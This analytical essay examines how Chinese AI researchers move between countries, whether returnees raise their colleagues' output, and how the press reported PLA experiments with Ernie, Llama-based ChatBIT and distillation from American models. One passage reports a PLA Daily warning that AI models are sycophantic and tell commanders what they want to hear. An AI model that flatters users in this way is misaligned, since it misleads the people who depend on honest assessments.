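Ma and Yang say more people are staying in China because jobs in the country's AI industry are easier to find and American visas are harder to get. The rule they cite is a proclamation from May 2020, during Donald Trump's first term. It suspended the entry of Chinese graduate students and researchers with past or present ties to organisations that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use. Undergraduates are exempt. The proclamation was evidently still in force in November 2026, when, 凤凰网 reported, Ma called for its repeal in the Washington Post, arguing that American AI depends heavily on researchers from China.

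Rules from Trump's second term affect jobs more than study. His administration sharply raised the price of H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners, and in September 2026 a further fee of $103,265 on new H-1B visas was still a proposal, according to Stan.

Most of the shift towards working in China came before Trump returned to office. The share of Chinese-trained authors working there rose by 20 percentage points between 2019 and 2022 and by 12 between 2022 and 2025. The 2020 proclamation may have contributed, as may the pandemic, when both countries restricted travel, and the investigations of Chinese-born scientists that began in 2018, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. The newer measures came too late to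 have much effect on people who published at NeurIPS in 2025. Experts quoted in IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) say the same of visa limits and research cuts, because many of the people in the data chose America years ago.

A visa rule also mainly affects people who can't appear in a returnee profile. A professor who has spent twenty years in New York usually has permanent residence or citizenship, and complains about grants or promotion. A 22-year-old in Hefei who decides not to apply to Stanford has no American job to leave, so there is no return to report. Lee told Times Higher Education that this shrinking supply of students "may ultimately be larger than the departures".

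Some people who stay in China do not do so freely. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that the authorities were advising leading AI founders and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. *China is keeping its best AI talent to itself via travel restrictions* adds that China has barred the two co-founders of Manus, an AI start-up that Meta had agreed to buy, from leaving the country during an investigation of the sale. Such measures probably affect too few people to noticeably change a percentage of 10,280, but they affect the people companies most want to hire.

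### Foreign recruits

China has been much less successful at recruiting foreigners. In October 2026 The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), another New York Times report, described a new visa for scientists and generous research grants. But it also cited Ma and Yang's study, which found 30 Chinese researchers in American AI for every one who had gone the other way. In 2022 the ratio was 46 to one.

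Ma and Yang compare where people took their first degree with where they work now, so the "one" in the ratio is someone with an American first degree who works in China. IANS describes this person as a researcher who "made the reverse move from the United States to China", which could be misread as including Ling Haibin and Cao Liangliang. Ling studied at Peking University, so he would appear in the data as a Chinese researcher working in China, exactly as if he had never left. About 1,800 of the sampled authors were Chinese-trained and worked abroad. Even if all of them were in the United States, a ratio of 30 to one would mean only about 60 American-trained authors in China.

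The study's "net loss" of 1,729 researchers for China and "net gain" of 2,145 for the United States are the differences between how many researchers took a first degree in each country and how many work there. These differences built up over whole careers, so they don't measure departures in 2025.

Yaghi's move is therefore unusual as well as prominent. He is an immigrant to the United States with no earlier career in China to return to. A reader who sees him listed third of ten could easily think he is part of a trend that the AI data do not show.

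### What returnees do for their colleagues

Profiles of returnees may be justified even if few researchers return, because one person can change a laboratory. Shihang Ru, Heiwai Tang and two colleagues tested this in a 2026 working paper, which SCCEI summarises. They used more than 600,000 papers published in selective journals between 2003 and 2022, guessed ethnicity from names, and defined a returnee as an ethnically Chinese scientist whose affiliation changed from a foreign institution to one in China.

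To separate the effect of working with a returnee from the general benefit of working with someone abroad, they looked at scientists in China who already had foreign co-authors before first writing a paper with a returnee. A citation-based measure of those scientists' work rose by about 8 per cent in the year of that paper and by about 15 per cent three years later. Scientists who had never worked with a returnee or a foreigner also seemed to benefit. At a typical institution, one additional returnee was associated with a gain of roughly 17 per cent in the quality of their work.

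The 15 per cent figure is more convincing because it comes from tracking the same people over time, although a scientist whose work is already improving may find it easier to attract a returnee as a partner. The 17 per cent figure is harder to interpret. A university that has just received money can hire a returnee and buy better equipment in the same year, and its other scientists would improve even without the returnee. The economists adjusted for the institution's existing strength, which only partly solves this problem. The gains were concentrated in chemistry and physics, and were weak or absent in the life sciences. The study did not select scientists for working on AI, a field where researchers share so much through preprints and public code that a colleague with foreign experience may add less.

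The few AI returnees whose careers are on record suggest that the effect can still be large. Of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's group who went to China, five became professors at leading universities, two took senior jobs at large technology companies and two founded companies. One founder, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Chinese companies act as if returnees are valuable. KrASIA found several recruiting at NeurIPS, including Taobao. Alibaba owns both Taobao and the SCMP, so it has a modest interest in stories that make returning to China look attractive.

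Shi's profile of Cao contains an older example. Tang Xiao'ou took his doctorate at MIT and went to teach at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in 1998. A table of migration would count him as one person, but he recruited graduates from the mainland, including Cao, to his laboratory, and the AI company SenseTime grew out of that laboratory.

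## Reports on military research and the use of American models

PLA scientists rarely talk to reporters, unlike professors who change universities, who often explain their moves, so the SCMP's stories on military AI depend on what the PLA and its suppliers publish. A procurement notice shows that a military office wanted to buy a system and probably had a budget for it, but neither a notice nor a journal paper shows that soldiers are using the system. To show that, a reporter would need something like a delivery record, footage from an exercise or an account from someone who has operated it.

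Articles that the PLA writes for its own troops are the easiest of these documents to report accurately. In June 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) covered a warning in PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, about the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. This tendency comes partly from training models to give answers that people rate highly, since people like to be agreed with. PLA Daily warned that a commander who has already settled on a plan will get an assessment that supports it and hear less about the alternatives. Liu attributes the argument to PLA Daily throughout and calls the newspaper a mouthpiece, so readers know whose view they are getting. The article is good evidence that someone with access to PLA Daily is worried. PLA Daily also stated that the PLA is rapidly bringing generative AI into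 command and intelligence work, but the article is weaker evidence for this because a writer who warns of a danger has a reason to make it sound close.

Claims about performance need more care. The Decoder's *Chinese researchers experiment with LLMs to control military drones* summarises an SCMP story about a system that combines a language model with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The system analyses the drone's sensor data, turns the result into ordinary language for the language model, and revises its attack up to ten times a second. It "reportedly" outperforms skilled human operators, but this is only the researchers' claim, and its value depends on how good the operators were and whether anyone flew a real aircraft.

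### The Ernie report

The South China Morning Post's best-known mistake in this field is *China’s military lab AI connects to commercial large language models*, published on 12 January 2024. It reported that a PLA laboratory had connected its own AI to two commercial chatbots, Baidu's Ernie and iFlyTek's Spark. The military system supposedly turned sensor data and frontline reports into text or images, sent them to the chatbots and generated follow-up questions without human involvement. The article was based on a paper by Sun Yifeng and colleagues at the PLA's Information Engineering University, published in the December 2023 issue of *Command Control & Simulation*.

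The SCMP first reported that the laboratory had "forged a physical link" with the chatbots. This implied that Baidu had knowingly worked with the PLA, which might lead to US sanctions. Baidu's shares fell by 7 per cent in New York that Friday and by 11.5 per cent in Hong Kong on the Monday, according to Yicai Global's *Baidu’s ChatGPT-Like Ernie Bot Is Not Linked to Chinese Army*. The Hong Kong fall reduced the company's value by about HK$36 billion. Baidu told the SCMP on Saturday that it had no partnership with the university and knew nothing of the project. On Monday it added that anyone who used Ernie for such a paper would have used the functions open to every user, according to AP's *Tech firm Baidu denies report that its Ernie AI chatbot is linked* (2024). The SCMP changed its wording to say that the laboratory had "tested its AI system on" the chatbots. It flagged the change only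 at 6.04 on Monday evening, after the day's trading, according to Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu*.

Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, also translated much of Sun's paper and found that the experiments amounted to three questions and three answers. The researchers described Libyan air defences and an American force that included 24 F-111F bombers, and asked Ernie how the Americans would attack. Its answer included sending half of the F-111Fs on reconnaissance. They then asked how Libya should respond, and Ernie's answer was to concentrate missiles around likely targets such as Tripoli and Benghazi. Finally, they gave Spark a map of the 1991 Gulf War and asked where each army would go next.

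The SCMP described the Libyan test as a simulation of an American invasion in 2011, in which the models "successfully predicted the next move of the US military". The date is wrong, because F-111Fs bombed Libya in 1986 and the US Air Force retired them in the 1990s. Pekingnology points out that Ernie's training data may well have included accounts of so famous a raid, in which case the model was reproducing known events rather than predicting them. The wrong date obscures this flaw in the test. Sun's team found the answers too general to be of much use, and the SCMP did report that Ernie's forecasts were sometimes vague. It also reported that the military AI had drawn the Gulf War map. Sun's team, however, wrote that they had turned a map of a classic battle into an image, and Pekingnology found two published maps with the same arrows.

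A more basic problem is that the military AI probably didn't exist. Sun's team proposed a design for a "situation awareness agent" and called their work a preliminary idea and attempt. The SCMP's line about a process free of human involvement comes from the team's definition of what such an agent would do. The Chinese word, 全自动, does mean "fully automatic", although Pekingnology calls the line a mistranslation. The SCMP mistakenly reported an aim as a description of the test. Its correction removed the phrase that had hurt Baidu but kept the claim that there was an AI system to test.

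The SCMP told readers that Sun's team gave no details of the link between the two systems and that the work was preliminary. An editor could have taken the missing details as a reason to doubt the link. Pekingnology goes too far in the other direction when it denies that the researchers experimented on Ernie at all, since they asked it military questions and published the answers. Richard Windsor, an analyst quoted by Mobile World Live, called the connection between Ernie and the PLA "tenuous at best", which seems about right.

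### ChatBIT

A better-documented case came ten months later from Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, rather than from the SCMP. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, Reuters) reported that six Chinese researchers had used Meta's Llama to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering military questions. *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) described the same research for Jamestown.

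Two of the researchers, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. Others came from two civilian universities, the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University. The last three letters of "ChatBIT" are the initials of the Beijing Institute of Technology, so civilian researchers may have built much of the system.

The team started from a Llama model with 13 billion parameters and fine-tuned it on 100,000 records of military dialogue. Cheung cites their paper in describing a cheap way to do this, called low-rank adaptation. It leaves each of the model's original weight matrices, *W*, as it was and trains a small addition, so that the model uses

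*W* + *BA*

where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. In a 13-billion-parameter Llama, a typical *W* has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million entries. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, a common choice, the two have about 82,000 entries between them.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that the 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is a little unfair, because developers need trillions of tokens for the original training but far less data for fine-tuning. Vicuna-13B, a chatbot also built on Llama, was fine-tuned on about 70,000 conversations.

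Accounts differ on which Llama model the team used. Pomfret and Pang named Llama 2 13B and dated its release to February 2023, but Meta released the first Llama that February and Llama 2 in July. What appears to be a later version of the Reuters story, carried by Pakistan Today, calls the model "an earlier Llama 13B". Cheung connects the model to Llama 2, but the details he gives, a training set of one trillion tokens and a paper from February 2023, belong to the first Llama. The team very probably used the first Llama, though a commentary from a Singapore institute, RSIS (2025), still named Llama 2 that July.

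Reuters reported that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4, and that the researchers had not explained how they defined performance. Cheung's account makes clear that the 90 per cent figure describes Vicuna, the model ChatBIT beat, though many readers will have taken it to describe ChatBIT itself. In the March 2023 announcement that Cheung cites, Vicuna's developers claimed 90 per cent of the quality of ChatGPT, an older and weaker system than GPT-4, which they used only as the judge. They called the test unscientific.

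ChatBIT's scores are more modest evidence. It beat Vicuna on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. A model trained on military dialogue tends to use military phrasing, so it can score higher on these measures without being much more accurate. Cheung does give one example of greater accuracy, in which ChatBIT correctly answered a question about the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna answered it incorrectly.

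Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the researchers had not specified whether anyone had put it into service. They hoped to extend it later to strategic planning and command decisions. Cheung nonetheless concluded that adapted Llama models "are improving the country's national defense capabilities". He inferred a working capability from a paper, as the SCMP did with Ernie. Another paper he describes has a firmer result, though only in simulation. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state defence company, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar while a second program made the quick adjustments. The combination raised the program's reward score, which the researchers defined themselves, by 25 to 31 per cent.

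Meta replied that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". In a further statement, it dismissed the role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model as irrelevant when China was investing so heavily in AI. The first reply was true, but Meta has few ways to enforce its terms on a file that anyone can download. The second was self-interested but reasonable. Just Security similarly argued that China's use of a model from early 2023 was no threat, because China already had numerous models of its own that matched, and in some cases surpassed, those from US companies. Fortune (2024) reported that Meta opened Llama to the US military and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir days after the Reuters story.

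### Distillation from American models

By 2026 the argument had moved from downloaded models to the outputs of models that American companies keep on their own servers. At the end of July Reuters published a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, and AsiaOne in Singapore ran it as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Cheung had analysed more than 60 of the papers, and Reuters found another two dozen cases with military links in the literature.

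In one paper, researchers at PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could summarize code inside military networks. Reuters described this as using GPT-3.5 to process "sensitive military source code". But the researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, and sending secret code to an American company would have been a serious leak. It seems likelier that they used less sensitive code for the training and kept the secret code for the Chinese model.

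At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a program that sorts social media posts. Both papers show PLA-linked researchers learning from American models, but neither was a frontier model. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and Haiku was the smallest model in the Claude 3 family.

Other cases in the review may involve no American model. The PLA's National University of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model to fit on a drone, and the Academy of Military Science did something similar for target recognition in simulated operations at sea. Engineers everywhere compress large models this way, often starting with their own. The total of more than 80 is therefore good evidence that Chinese military researchers use distillation widely, but it does not show how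 often they copied OpenAI or Anthropic.

The Chinese government rejects the accusations as American "hegemonism" and says that US firms do the same. Moonshot denied the Trump administration's allegation that it had built its Kimi K3 model by distillation, and credited its own innovations. Anthropic said it does not sell access to Claude in China. Reuters asked the PLA, the foreign ministry, the White House, the Pentagon and OpenAI for comment, and none responded.

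In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory that accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and the SCMP's owner, Alibaba, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). This accusation is separate from the military papers. A PLA unit that trains a small model on GPT-3.5's summaries needs only a few thousand answers and can do so without Alibaba's help. A company that wants to improve a general model needs far more answers and, if the Americans have blocked it, a way to hide its identity. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on China, said the method relied on proxy networks and fraudulent accounts.

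It is clearer that the companies distilled American models than how much they gained from doing so. The two committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that one unnamed US official called distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

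### Procurement notices and Alibaba's Qwen

The House report of 20 November 2026 is mainly about American businesses. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes its focus on Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere, which had all adopted Chinese models. The committees also reviewed Chinese military purchasing records, which *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (IANS, 2026) summarises. In October 2024 the PLA sought Zhipu's GLM models for an office network. In January 2026 it sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. In a notice of 10 July, it requested DeepSeek at a cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems, to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

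These notices are better evidence of military demand than any of the papers, because an office that asks for bids expects to spend money, while an academic may only be speculating. But they describe purchases the PLA wanted to make, and the committees did not identify a live operation in which it had used DeepSeek. *Artificial Eyes*, a study of Chinese military intelligence by the security company Recorded Future, qualifies its claims appropriately: the PLA has shown "clear interest" in generative AI for intelligence work, has "likely" bought some, and has "very likely" adapted foreign and Chinese models together with the defence industry.

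The notices also don't show that Alibaba helped. Qwen is an open-weight model, so the PLA can run it without asking Alibaba, just as Geng and Li could use Llama without asking Meta. The committees had slightly more evidence about Zhipu. People associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited its Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August, and the committees had "moderate confidence" that this indicated a channel between the unit and the company. They did not say what the visitors discussed.

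The SCMP had mentioned Alibaba in its coverage before the advisory. In *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, published on 26 June 2026, Magnier (2026) reported on a session of the House Select Committee on China whose witnesses included David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The SCMP listed both Alibaba and Anthropic among the story's keywords, so it did not try to keep its owner out of the story. It gave both sides in the line under the headline, reporting that witnesses said technology theft had strengthened Beijing, "while others caution against broad anti-China measures".

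This reporting is fair, and more careful than the Ernie story, in which the SCMP stated a link between Baidu and the PLA as fact and added Baidu's denial later. Baidu is one of Alibaba's main competitors in AI, so the SCMP was less careful in a story that hurt a competitor of its owner than in one about the owner itself. Two stories can't establish a bias, and the difference may have arisen because a reporter at a public hearing can quote witnesses on each side, while a reporter with a confusing Chinese paper must interpret it alone. The September advisory allows a closer comparison, because the agencies made the same accusation against Alibaba and five other companies on the same day. A story about it could be accurate and still favor Alibaba if it put DeepSeek in the headline and Alibaba in a list near the end.
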